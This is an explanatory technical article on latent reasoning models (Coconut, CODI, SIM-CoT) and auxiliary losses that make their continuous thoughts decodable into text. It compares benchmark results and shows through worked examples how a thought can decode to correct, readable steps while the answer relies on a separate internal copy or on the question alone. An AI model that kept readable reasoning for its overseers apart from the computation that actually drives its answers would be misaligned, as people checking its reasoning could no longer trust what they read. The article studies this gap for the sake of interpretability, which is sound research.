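# Auxiliary decoding losses that keep continuous thoughts translatable into text

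## What continuous thoughts are and how a loss can keep them readable

A continuous thought is a vector that a language model computes and feeds back to itself as a reasoning step, where it would otherwise write a word. Models trained to work this way, called latent reasoning models, usually need fewer steps than models that reason in text, but a person checking their reasoning sees only lists of numbers. An auxiliary decoding loss is meant to make this reasoning readable. It is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the model when a decoder can turn its vectors back into written reasoning. Such a loss can make text recoverable, but separate experiments are needed to determine whether that text describes the computation behind the answer or is a summary carried alongside it.

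### Words, vectors and written reasoning

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 still used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). Between input and output, the model works only with vectors. It converts each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then alters step by step, mixing in information from earlier positions. These internal vectors are called hidden vectors, or hidden states. They hold 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2,048 in the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the two models that Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained for *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* The word "latent" refers to this internal space, which Yu, Chen and colleagues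 (2026), in *The Latent Space*, contrast with the "explicit" space of tokens that people can read.

The output head, the last layer of the model, converts a hidden vector back into word probabilities. If $h_t$ is the final hidden vector at position $t$ and $W$ is the matrix of the output head, then

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

Each row of $W$ belongs to one token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W$ by $h_t$ gives each token a score based on how well its row lines up with $h_t$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary generation, the model picks a token from this distribution, looks up the token's vector, and uses it as the next input.

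A written chain of thought uses the same loop for reasoning: the model writes intermediate steps before the answer, and each step becomes input for the steps after it. The standard training data for latent reasoning in arithmetic is GSM8K-Aug, an expansion of a set of grade-school word problems to about 385,000 examples. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, describe how its makers generated the examples with GPT-4 and stripped the prose from the solutions, so that only equations remain. One problem concerns a company with 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% a bonus, and asks how many got neither. The reference steps are 600×30/100 = 180, 600×10/100 = 60, 180+60 = 240 and 600−240 = 360. (The solution assumes that nobody got both.)

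The usual logic benchmark is ProsQA, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Its puzzles chain together invented categories. For example, if Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, is Tom a lempus or a scrompus? The reference steps are the links of that chain, which are hard to find among the many statements that lead elsewhere. An average puzzle has 23 names and categories joined by 36 links, and the shortest path to the right answer is about four steps. Every question offers two options, so guessing gets half of them right.

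### Coconut and CODI

Hao and colleagues proposed ProsQA together with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question opens latent mode, in which the model skips the output head and the choice of a token and uses the hidden vector $h_t$ directly as its next input. After a fixed number of these steps, a closing marker switches the model back to generating text, and it writes the answer.

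Training is awkward because the data contain equations, and nobody knows what the right vector for an equation would be. Hao and colleagues therefore replace the text in stages. On the employee problem, the model first learns to write all four equations. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the equation for 180, and the model learns to write the other three equations and the answer. Two stages later, six thoughts have replaced the first three equations. A last stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes any text left before the answer. The loss at each stage covers only the remaining text, so the thoughts have no targets of their own. But gradients, which determine how training adjusts each number, flow back through the thoughts from the later text, so a thought changes according to how much it helps the model predict what follows.

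GPT-2 trained in these stages solved 34.1% of the arithmetic test problems. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained directly on the final format, accuracy fell to 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model trained only on questions and answers. A model trained to write out its reasoning scored higher than all three, at 42.9%.

CODI, the method of Shen and colleagues, gets by without stages. One model does two jobs in the same training run. As the teacher it learns to write the reasoning and the answer in text. As the student it sees only the question, produces six continuous thoughts, passing each through a small extra network before feeding it back, and then answers. A third term ties the two together:

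$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}.$$

The first two terms are ordinary word-prediction losses. The distillation term, $L_{\text{KD}}$, measures the distance between the teacher's and student's hidden vectors only at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer, and averages it over all layers. Gradients flow only through the student's vectors. The idea is that the teacher's vector at the colon contains information from the preceding equations. To match it, the student needs the same information, which it is meant to get from its thoughts.

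Shen and colleagues drop the last equation from the teacher's text. Otherwise, on the employee problem, the teacher could copy 360 from that equation, and its vector at the colon would hold little of the reasoning. With the full method, GPT-2 reached 43.7% accuracy, close to the 44.1% it reached with written reasoning. Accuracy fell to 31.7% when the last equation was left in, and to 24.5% without the distillation term.

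Neither objective rewards a thought for being readable. Hao and colleagues say their loss encourages a thought to help with later predictions rather than to compress the text it replaced. They consider this an advantage because the model may find a better representation than language. The thoughts in CODI also have no targets to imitate, and the first of the six gets its training signal from six or more steps away. Cui and colleagues therefore class both methods as weakly supervised.

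### Reading a thought through the output head

Researchers can still inspect a thought in Coconut. It is the same kind of vector that the model passes to its output head when it writes text, so they can apply the head to it and see which tokens score highest. This technique is called the logit lens or vocabulary projection. nostalgebraist, who introduced it, applied it to GPT-2's middle layers and warned that it reveals some, but probably not all, of the information in the vectors.

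In an example from Shen and colleagues, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as many on Tuesday, and his total through Wednesday is 41 miles. The problem asks how far he walked on Wednesday. The output head gives 24 as the top token at the marker that opens latent mode. The second, fourth and sixth thoughts all give 28, and the thoughts between them give punctuation. The model then answers 13, which is correct. A reader who knows the solution can recognize 4×6 = 24 and 4+24 = 28, but has to infer the operations and their inputs, because the top tokens don't include the multiplication and plus signs or show which numbers were combined.

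This limit comes from the output head, which assigns one score to each vocabulary entry and so ranks candidates for a single slot. Taking the top five tokens does not help much, because they are alternatives for that slot, not a sequence. (The second thought in Walt's problem has 28 on top, and "self", 32 and 24 further down.) To produce a phrase, a model has to pick a token, feed it back and run again, and latent reasoning removes that loop. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, name two kinds of content that the technique therefore misses: concepts that take more than one token to write, and directions in the vector space that do not line up with any vocabulary entry. GPT-2 may need several tokens even for a decimal such as 0.5, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to let the token "5" stand for the whole decimal. Results from reading such fragments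 on Coconut and CODI are fairly encouraging, but nothing in the training of either model guarantees them.

### Adding a loss for recovered text

An auxiliary decoding loss puts readability into the objective. In its general form the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_k \log q(s_k \mid z_k).$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th continuous thought, $s_k$ is the reference step it should encode, and $q$ is the probability the decoder assigns to that step. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much recovering the text matters relative to answering correctly. The decoder writes one token at a time, so it can produce a whole equation or sentence from one thought, whereas the output head gives only a single token. For the first thought in the employee problem, $L_{\text{text}}$ is low only if the decoder, starting from that vector, assigns high probability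 to each symbol of "600×30/100 = 180" in turn.

The gradient of the decoding loss adjusts the decoder, if the decoder is trainable, and then continues into $z_k$ and the layers that computed it, so the model learns to produce vectors that a decoder can use. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets up the simplest case, with a separate decoder that is discarded after training. The text to recover can be one step per thought or the entire chain at once, and *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) defines a loss of each kind. The text loss can also shape the reasoning model indirectly. A developer can first train a vector space together with a decoder, freeze the decoder, and then train the reasoning model to produce points in that space, where the text loss has already determined what each region decodes to.

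A reader can instead be fitted after the model is trained. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduces the tuned lens, which refines the logit lens by training a small translation layer for each block of a frozen model. This leaves the model's own vectors unchanged, so any intermediate result the reader finds there came from the model's original training. But if a decoder is trained jointly with the model, the result may be there because the decoding loss trained the model to include it.

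A loss that ties each thought to one reference step also partly conflicts with the original motive for latent reasoning. Hao and colleagues wanted thoughts that were free to differ from the text they replaced, and reported signs that a single thought could keep several possible next steps open. Whether restricting that freedom is a real drawback depends on how useful it was.

### Decodability and causal dependence

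An auxiliary decoding loss directly trains for decodability, which is how well reasoning text can be recovered from a thought. It has no term for causal dependence, which is how much the answer changes when someone changes the thought's content.

Suppose that, on Walt's problem, a thought decodes to "4+24 = 28" and the model answers 13. If the model gets 13 by subtracting what the thought holds from 41, then replacing the 28 with a 30 should change the answer to 11. If the answer stays at 13, the model reached it by some other route, and the 28 was correct and readable but the model did not use it. An observer who sees only the decoded text and the answer cannot tell these cases apart, because both look like correct reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note of their own results that finding the reference steps in a model's thoughts does not prove that the model uses them. Under the stricter definition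 in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), an explainable thought should decode into the reasoning that the answer actually follows.

When a decoder is fluent, some of the recovered text may come from the decoder and not from the thought. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), which uses discrete codes instead of continuous vectors, reports a decoder that wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" and "miles" for "meters". The paper treats these errors as harmless, and they probably are for the arithmetic, but they show the decoder filling gaps with plausible words.

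Researchers measure causal dependence by deleting a thought, adding noise to it, or replacing it with the thought from another question, and then checking the answer. They can expect some answers to stay the same, because the question remains visible to the model while it answers, so the model can learn a shortcut that bypasses the thoughts. Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with a model that had no thoughts. They trained GPT-2 on the Coconut schedule, removing the written steps stage by stage, but put no thoughts in their place. This model solved 21.6% of arithmetic problems, well short of Coconut's 34.1%, but reached 95.5% on ProsQA, against Coconut's 97.0%. A model can therefore do nearly as well on ProsQA without thoughts, although this does not establish that Coconut ignores its thoughts there.

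## SIM-CoT: a separate decoder that writes out each step

Coconut's thoughts raise its accuracy on arithmetic, but Wei and colleagues found that training GPT-2 with more of them could cause training to collapse. Their version of Coconut adds a pair of thoughts for each equation it removes from the text. Accuracy generally rose as they went from one pair to four. After the fifth pair, it dropped to as low as 12.5% and then fluctuated. A GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers got 19.1% in their experiments.

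SIM-CoT, short for "supervised implicit chain-of-thought", trains a second network, the decoder, alongside the reasoning model. The decoder has to write out one reference step from each thought, and training uses its errors to update both networks.

### How unsupervised thoughts collapse

To see what had gone wrong, Wei and colleagues applied the output head to the thoughts and looked at the eight highest-scoring tokens. These included both numbers and operators such as plus and minus in a healthy model, but were almost all numbers in the failed one. Losing the operators is a serious problem for arithmetic because the result of a step with 120 and 36 depends on whether it adds or subtracts them.

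They also measured how far apart the thoughts lay, as the average distance between any two of the $K$ vectors:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_2 .$$

This distance was 20.30 with one pair of thoughts and 28.34 in a run with five pairs that trained normally. In the failed run with five pairs it was 4.21, so the thoughts were nearly identical. Their distance from the center of the model's token vectors had also grown from 28.34 to 39.39, which Wei and colleagues interpret as a loss of connection to the vocabulary. The second measure is a weaker warning sign, because it was 36.20 in the model with one pair, which did not fail.

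Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing step-level supervision. Coconut's loss doesn't specify which thought should hold which equation, so it doesn't penalize thoughts for all holding the same thing. The training data may make this worse, since most GSM8K-Aug problems take two to four steps and a fifth pair seldom has an equation to replace. But the healthy run with five pairs shows that weak supervision allows the collapse without making it inevitable.

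With even less supervision, thoughts barely help. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B learned its thoughts from the outcome alone, without Coconut's gradual replacement of text. It did not materially beat a model that answered directly, which scored 32.98%. The same Llama with written reasoning scored 60.20%. Hao and colleagues had seen the same pattern on GPT-2 when they skipped the gradual replacement, so a larger model does not fix the problem.

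### One training step, followed through

SIM-CoT leaves the way the model reasons unchanged. Let $U^{(0)}$ be the question as a sequence of token vectors, and let $H_\theta$ be the reasoning model, with weights $\theta$, which returns the last-layer hidden vector at the final position. The model computes each thought from everything before it and appends it to the sequence:

$$z_k = H_\theta\big(U^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad U^{(k)} = U^{(k-1)} \oplus z_k .$$

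The decoder is a language model with the same architecture as the reasoning model and its own weights $\phi$. It receives $z_k$ as if it were the vector of a first token, and then writes the reference step $s_k$ one token at a time. It does not receive the question or any other thought. If $y_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of step $k$, the step loss is

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi\big(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t}\big).$$

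The answer loss is the ordinary word-prediction loss on the answer, given the question and all the thoughts. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses.

In the problem about the 600 employees, with one thought per equation, the model processes the question and produces $z_1$, from which the decoder has to write "600×30/100 = 180". If the decoder gives the first symbol, 600, a probability of 0.8 and the multiplication sign only 0.25, those two symbols add $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ and $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ to the loss. The larger penalty falls on the operator, which is what the collapsed thoughts had lost, and training will change $z_1$ to indicate multiplication more clearly.

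The model appends $z_1$ and computes $z_2$, and the decoder starts afresh and writes "600×10/100 = 60". The third equation, "180+60 = 240", is harder because neither 180 nor 60 is in the question, and the decoder cannot look them up in $z_1$ or $z_2$. So $z_3$ has to carry both numbers, which the model can take from the earlier thoughts or recompute from the question. After the fourth thought, which should decode to "600−240 = 360", the model writes its answer and the answer loss scores it.

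During training, the decoder always receives the correct earlier symbols of the equation, a practice called teacher forcing. Given "180+60 =", a decoder that can add will produce 240 without using the thought. A low loss on this step therefore shows that $z_3$ identifies the two numbers and the operation, but not that the reasoning model has done the sum. The fourth thought does need to contain 240, because its equation uses that number as an input. But the decoder could work out the final result, 360, from "600−240 =", so the step loss can be low even if none of the four thoughts contains 360.

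The decoder's errors reach the reasoning model by the chain rule:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{step},k}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{step},k}}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{dz_k}{d\theta}.$$

The first factor comes from backpropagating through the decoder. It gives the direction to change each number in $z_k$ to make the equation easier to write. The second factor describes how $z_k$ depends on the reasoning model's weights. Because the model computes $z_k$ from a sequence that includes the earlier thoughts, this factor also includes how those thoughts depend on the weights. An error on "180+60" can change how the model computes $z_1$ and $z_2$. So each thought in SIM-CoT gets a signal from its own equation and from later equations that build on it, whereas in CODI both the answer loss and the distillation term apply only after the last thought. SIM-CoT's answer loss also sends a gradient through the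 same thoughts, and directly through the question.

Wei and colleagues added this scheme to both older methods, Coconut and CODI. With Coconut, a new stage begins every three epochs (passes through the data), and training continues for 15 more epochs after the last pair of thoughts is added. With CODI, they added the step loss to the three existing loss terms.

After training, the reasoning model answers without the decoder, so running it takes the same compute as plain Coconut or CODI. On GPT-2, the Coconut version uses an average of 12.2 tokens for thoughts and answer together, compared with 27.6 for written reasoning. Training takes more compute because it also runs a second language model of the same size. Anyone who wants to inspect a thought can keep the decoder and run it separately.

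### Accuracy on arithmetic

The table gives the accuracies that Wei and colleagues report on the GSM8K test problems, in percent. All models trained on GSM8K-Aug.

| Reasoning model | Base method | Without decoder | With decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
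| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

SIM-CoT improves Coconut the most, by 8.2 points on GPT-2 and 9.0 on the 1B Llama. On GPT-2, this also puts Coconut 2.1 points above written reasoning. CODI gains between 0.6 and 3.4 points. The paper's introduction gives the gain over CODI on GPT-2 as 4.3 points, but the results table shows 0.6. Written reasoning stays well ahead on the two largest models, by 7.6 points on the 8B model.

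The models were also tested on three benchmarks they had not been trained on: SVAMP (simple problems with varied wording), GSM-Hard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers) and MultiArith (multi-step problems). Averaged over the three, the decoder added 4.3 points to Coconut on GPT-2 and 9.0 on the 1B Llama, but at most 1.0 point to CODI on any model. The 8B model with SIM-CoT averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.6% for written reasoning. Most of that lead comes from CODI, which reached 64.4% without the decoder.

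SIM-CoT was meant to prevent collapse, so the test with more thoughts is important. Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2 with one to eight pairs of thoughts and found that SIM-CoT beat Coconut at every setting and did not break down at eight pairs. But they plot the best result for each setting, which shows how well training can go and is weak evidence of how often it fails. The original complaint about Coconut was how often training failed.

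Unexpectedly, decoders larger than the reasoning model lowered its accuracy. With a 1B Llama as the reasoning model and CODI as the base method, accuracy was 52.7% without a decoder, 56.1% with a 1B decoder, 50.4% with a 3B decoder, and 50.0% with an 8B decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder from the same 1B model already shares the vector space of the thoughts, while a larger one needs an extra projection that introduces mismatches. A larger decoder may also guess more of each equation from its opening symbols, so the thought needs to carry less information. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, but it does show that rewarding readable thoughts can lower accuracy when the decoder is poorly matched to the reasoning model.

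The SIM-CoT paper also tests soft thinking, which needs no training and mixes each thought with an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by the output head's probabilities. It raised SIM-CoT's score on GPT-2 from 44.8% to 45.0%, a negligible gain.

### How much of the gain is due to the decoder

The 3.4-point gain over CODI on the 1B Llama depends on a low baseline. Wei and colleagues measured CODI at 52.7%, but Shen and colleagues had reported 55.6% for the same method and model. Shen and colleagues also reported a higher accuracy for written reasoning, 61.6% compared with 58.4% in the SIM-CoT comparison. On GPT-2, CODI's published accuracy of 43.7% is higher than the 42.6% that Wei and colleagues got by adding the decoder to CODI.

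Other groups have since compared the two methods under equal conditions. Cui and colleagues used the original teams' released models where they could, and measured 55.57% for CODI and 56.03% for SIM-CoT on the 1B Llama. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, also ran the released models and got 55.5% and 56.1%. Half a point is about six of the 1,319 test problems. On GPT-2, Cui and colleagues measured a higher score for CODI (43.59%) than for SIM-CoT (42.23%).

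Those comparisons rely on one trained copy of each model. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, retrained both methods and averaged five runs. CODI reached 53.03% and SIM-CoT 53.95%, both lower than the released models. The CODI result is close to the 52.7% baseline that Wei and colleagues used, so that baseline may well be a fair figure for a retrained CODI. But a typical retrained SIM-CoT does not reach 56.1% either. When both methods are retrained, the decoder seems to add between half a point and one point on this model. SIM-CoT does not keep that advantage on other tests, and was slightly behind CODI on SVAMP (58.62% against 60.26%) and MultiArith (97.78% against 99.11%).

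The form of the reference steps also matters. When Yerram and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of the data that explains each step in a sentence, CODI scored 47.82% and SIM-CoT only 44.35%. A likely reason is that the step loss covers every word. Nearly every symbol in an equation affects the answer, but sentences contain many words that don't, and SIM-CoT's thoughts still have to help the decoder predict them. CODI has no step loss, so its thoughts can leave out the wording.

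Coconut's gain of 8.2 points has a more reliable baseline, since the 36.6% that Wei and colleagues measured for GPT-2 is higher than the 34.1% in the original Coconut paper. It is still unclear whether the gain requires a decoder. Cui and colleagues noticed that Coconut forgets earlier training stages as it moves to later ones. When they mixed examples from the earlier stages back in, accuracy on GPT-2 rose from 34.09% to 41.06% without a decoder or a new loss. That is most of the way to SIM-CoT's 44.8%, although the two results come from different training setups.

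These results make sense if Coconut's main weakness is that its intermediate steps lack guidance. Both a step loss and continued training on partly written solutions supply that guidance. CODI already gets a fairly rich signal from its teacher, so it has less to gain. Wei and colleagues did not compare their decoder with a loss that only pushes the thoughts apart, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the equations and how much from keeping the thoughts from becoming alike.

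There is no clear evidence that the step loss, by tying each thought to one equation, stops it from keeping several possibilities open, as was feared. Cui and colleagues drew 100 random answers to each question and counted the distinct ones. SIM-CoT averaged 13.57 on GPT-2 and 7.46 on the 1B Llama, compared with 12.96 and 6.39 for CODI. The count is only an indirect sign of what the thoughts contain, and they suspect that CODI's is low because CODI relies more on shortcuts. The added variety didn't help on GPT-2, where at least one of the 100 answers was right for 69.60% of questions with SIM-CoT and 70.43% with CODI.

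### What the decoded steps show

The case for SIM-CoT rests on interpretability as well as accuracy. Wei and colleagues also ran the decoder on the finished model's thoughts to show its reasoning. In one example, a GSM8K problem about 120 watermelons, the first thought decodes to 0.3×120 = 36, the second to 120−36 = 84, the third to ¾×84 = 63 and the fourth to 84−63 = 21, the correct answer. These equations are far easier to follow than the isolated numbers that the output head gives for CODI.

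However, the examples are a small selection, and the paper doesn't report how often the decoded steps are right across the test set. Ferreira and colleagues ran the released decoder on GSM8K and found its text noisy and repetitive, though it often contained numbers from the correct calculation. They also trained SIM-CoT on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with human-written explanations. On ECQA, the decoder wrote the same uninformative pattern, starting with "People", for every thought. The model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for a model without any thoughts. The step loss did not produce readable thoughts on this task, and they were evidently not necessary for good answers.

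Even the clean examples leave out some of the thoughts. A model with a fixed number of thoughts usually has some left over once it has covered the steps. Wei and colleagues report that these extra thoughts decode to the final answer again, and omit them from the illustrations as redundant. But those thoughts may be the most interesting ones for someone who wants to know where the answer comes from, because the model could be copying its answer from them. Omitting them makes the chain of equations look like the only route to the answer.

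The decoder may also be relying on familiar patterns. Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the GSM8K-Aug training examples reduce to 100 problem structures. A decoder that has learned these structures can produce a well-formed equation from a thought that specifies only part of it. In the watermelon example, 120 must have come through the thought, because the decoder never receives the question. But the results of the calculations may not have, since the decoder can work them out as it writes.

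In an appendix, Wei and colleagues offer the distances between thoughts as further evidence. The average distance was 32.81 with SIM-CoT, against 28.34 in the healthy Coconut run and 4.21 in the failed one, and the thoughts stayed near the center of the vocabulary, at a distance of 29.80. This is good evidence that the vectors did not collapse, but it is little evidence of what they mean, because vectors can be far apart without each encoding a different step of the solution.

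Wei and colleagues show that the thoughts contain enough information for a trained decoder to write plausible and often correct steps. They draw a broader conclusion, that the decoder gives direct visibility into how the model structures its reasoning, but they don't test this by changing a thought and checking the answer. On the watermelon problem, such a test could replace the second thought with one that decodes to 120−20 = 100, before the model computes the later thoughts. If the model follows the decoded steps, it should then compute ¾×100 = 75 and answer 25 instead of 21. Cui and colleagues later corrupted SIM-CoT's thoughts with noise, and the model lost most of its correct answers on GSM8K but very few on ProsQA. Because noise destroys everything in a vector at once, even the large drop on GSM8K cannot show that the model was using the particular equation that the decoder wrote.

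## How a thought can decode correctly while the answer ignores it

Even if SIM-CoT's training succeeds completely, so that the decoder writes every reference step and the model answers every question correctly, the answers could still be independent of everything the decoder reads. The decoding loss is low whenever the decoder can recover the step from somewhere in the thought, and the answer loss is low whenever the model answers correctly, by any route. Neither loss requires the decoder and the answer to use the same part of the vector, so a model can keep one copy of a result for the decoder and another for the answer without raising either loss. The decoder's copy is then readable and correct but has no effect on the answer.

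### A thought made of two numbers

As an illustration, take the question (3+4)×5 and a thought that consists of only two numbers, $s$ and $c$. The model stores the sum, 7, in both. The decoder reads $s$ and reports it as the result of the addition, and the model computes its answer as $5c$. With squared errors, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{text}} = (s-7)^2, \qquad L_{\text{answer}} = (5c-35)^2,$$

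and both are zero at $(s, c) = (7, 7)$. If someone now sets $s$ to 9, the decoder reports 9 but the model still answers 35. If they set $c$ to 9 instead, the decoder still reports 7 and the model answers 45.

If the thought instead holds a single number, $h$, that serves both purposes, the losses are $(h-7)^2$ and $(5h-35)^2$, which are again both zero at 7. But setting $h$ to 9 now changes both the report, to 9, and the answer, to 45. Both designs reach zero loss, and training does not push the two-number design to merge its copies, because $L_{\text{text}}$ does not depend on $c$ and $L_{\text{answer}}$ does not depend on $s$.

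Even if the decoded text and the answer reflect the same mistake, the answer may not depend on $s$. If the model miscalculates 3+4 as 8 and stores the 8 in both places, the decoder outputs 8 and the model outputs 40. The text correctly shows the source of the error, but editing $s$ would not change the answer.

In a real thought, the decoder and the answer may depend on partly overlapping information, which makes the answer's causal dependence on the decoded content a matter of degree. Suppose the decoder reads a number along a unit direction $u$ and the answer depends on the number along a unit direction $v$. Moving the thought by $\delta$ along $u$ changes the decoded number by $\delta$ and the number behind the answer by $\delta\,(u \cdot v)$. If $u \cdot v$ is 0.5, an edit that raises the decoded number from 7 to 9 raises the other number only from 7 to 8, and the answer becomes 40.

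A separate decoder makes it easier for the two directions to differ. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that with such a decoder, supervision of the steps no longer passes through the output head that produces the answer.

### Information present and information used

Researchers found the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's internal vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that a successful probe shows the vectors contain information about the property, but not that the network uses that information for its own predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some of the information may be left over from earlier processing.

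Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can recover a property that the task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses. Chance accuracy was 50%. Much of the information came from the network's initial word vectors, but accuracy was still about 63% when those vectors started as random numbers. In an artificial task with strings of letters, the networks even encoded the presence of a letter that the experimenters had inserted at random.

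Removing information from a model's vectors tests more directly whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on the language model BERT, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no simple probe could find the property. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet deleting this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Deleting detailed parts of speech, which a probe recovered with 89.5% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of that drop came from the number of directions deleted, since deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much the deletion mattered. Elazar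 and colleagues add that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries at an earlier layer, so their result applies only to the vectors they edited.

Nobody rewarded these networks for encoding tense or phrase boundaries. An auxiliary decoding loss does reward a model for encoding the reference steps, so finding them there is even weaker evidence that the model needs them. In terms of information theory, if $S$ is the reference step and $Z$ the thought, then

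$$I(S;Z) \ge H(S) - \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{text}}].$$

$H(S)$ measures how unpredictable the steps are, and $I(S;Z)$ measures how much a thought reveals about its step. Lowering the decoding loss raises the lower bound on $I(S;Z)$, but the formula does not include the answer. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* credits a reconstruction loss with keeping the reasoning faithfully encoded in the chain of thoughts. The thoughts can encode the reasoning faithfully even if the model does not use it to produce the answer.

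### Answering from the question

The two-number thought at least contains the information needed for the answer. If the model instead computes (3+4)×5 directly from the question, the thought still decodes to a correct 7, but changing the thought doesn't change the answer. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes a related risk. The output depends on both the question and the thoughts, so it can look plausible even when the thoughts have lost part of the problem.

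The model is especially likely to take the shortcut when the question is easy enough to answer without intermediate steps. A decoding loss doesn't prevent this, because it only penalizes unreadable thoughts. It may even improve the shortcut by teaching the model arithmetic that it can also use to answer directly.

### What the decoder adds

A decoder can also add content that the thought doesn't contain, such as the result of an equation it has half written. The information measure above can't detect this either. In the step 12×3 = 36, the 36 follows from 12×3, so a thought that encodes only the two factors and the operation already carries all the information in the equation.

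To separate the contributions, one can compare the probability of each symbol with and without the thought, keeping the earlier symbols the same. Suppose a decoder gives the opening 12 a probability of 0.9 with the thought and 0.01 without it. The thought has then raised the log-probability by $\ln(0.9/0.01) \approx 4.5$. If the probability of 36 after "12×3 =" is 0.98 in both cases, the gain is zero, and the appearance of 36 in the text is no evidence about the thought. (These probabilities are made up.)

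Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representations it is given. They propose giving the probe a second task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorizing. If it does well on both tasks, it may have memorized the real one too. Belinkov notes, however, that this method suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences.

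Fluent decoders make the problem worse because they bring knowledge from their own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that answer questions about another model's internal vectors. On a standard set of factual questions, a Llama model trained to read such vectors averaged 64%. The ordinary Llama also averaged 64% when it saw only the original text instead of the vectors.

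They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies. When only the model under study had learned these facts, the reader recovered none of them. When only the reader had learned them, it still produced the correct fact from the other model's vectors in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, so those answers came from its own knowledge. A decoder trained jointly with a reasoning model learns from the same problems, so their knowledge overlaps heavily and the decoder's own contributions are harder to spot.

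The decoder's strength can also affect what a thought contains. FLaRe, the method in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, compresses written solutions into short codes and trains a model to generate such codes as its thoughts. Replacing a one-billion-parameter decoder with a three-billion one improved both the decoded solutions and the model's answers. One explanation the paper offers is that the codes can omit details that a stronger decoder can restore. If so, this helps accuracy, but those details in the decoded text come from the decoder rather than the thought.

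### Decoders that see the question

A decoder that receives the question has even more information besides the thought. For (3+4)×5, it could write "3+4 = 7" from the question alone. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose decoder gets the user's profile and click history, the latent tokens, and the final output. This decoder could use the history and the recommendation to construct a sensible explanation that depends little on the latent tokens. The extra context also weakens the training of the thoughts, because the loss on text the decoder can infer from context does little to change them.

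Hiding the question from the decoder removes this route. SIM-CoT's decoder sees only one thought, and *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* also withholds the question and any accompanying image from its decoder, so that the thoughts have to contain all the context. This makes the text better evidence of what the thoughts contain. But the model still has the question when it answers, so only the decoder has to rely on the thoughts alone. The thoughts may also have to store names, units and other details that the decoder needs to write its sentences but that aren't needed for the answer.

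### Why the text and the answer might share content

One reason a model might still use one copy for both purposes is limited capacity. If a thought has room for only one number, it cannot hold separate copies for the decoder and the answer. Ravichander and colleagues found some support for this in their artificial task. As they reduced the network's vectors from 600 numbers to 10, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe detected the irrelevant letter less accurately.

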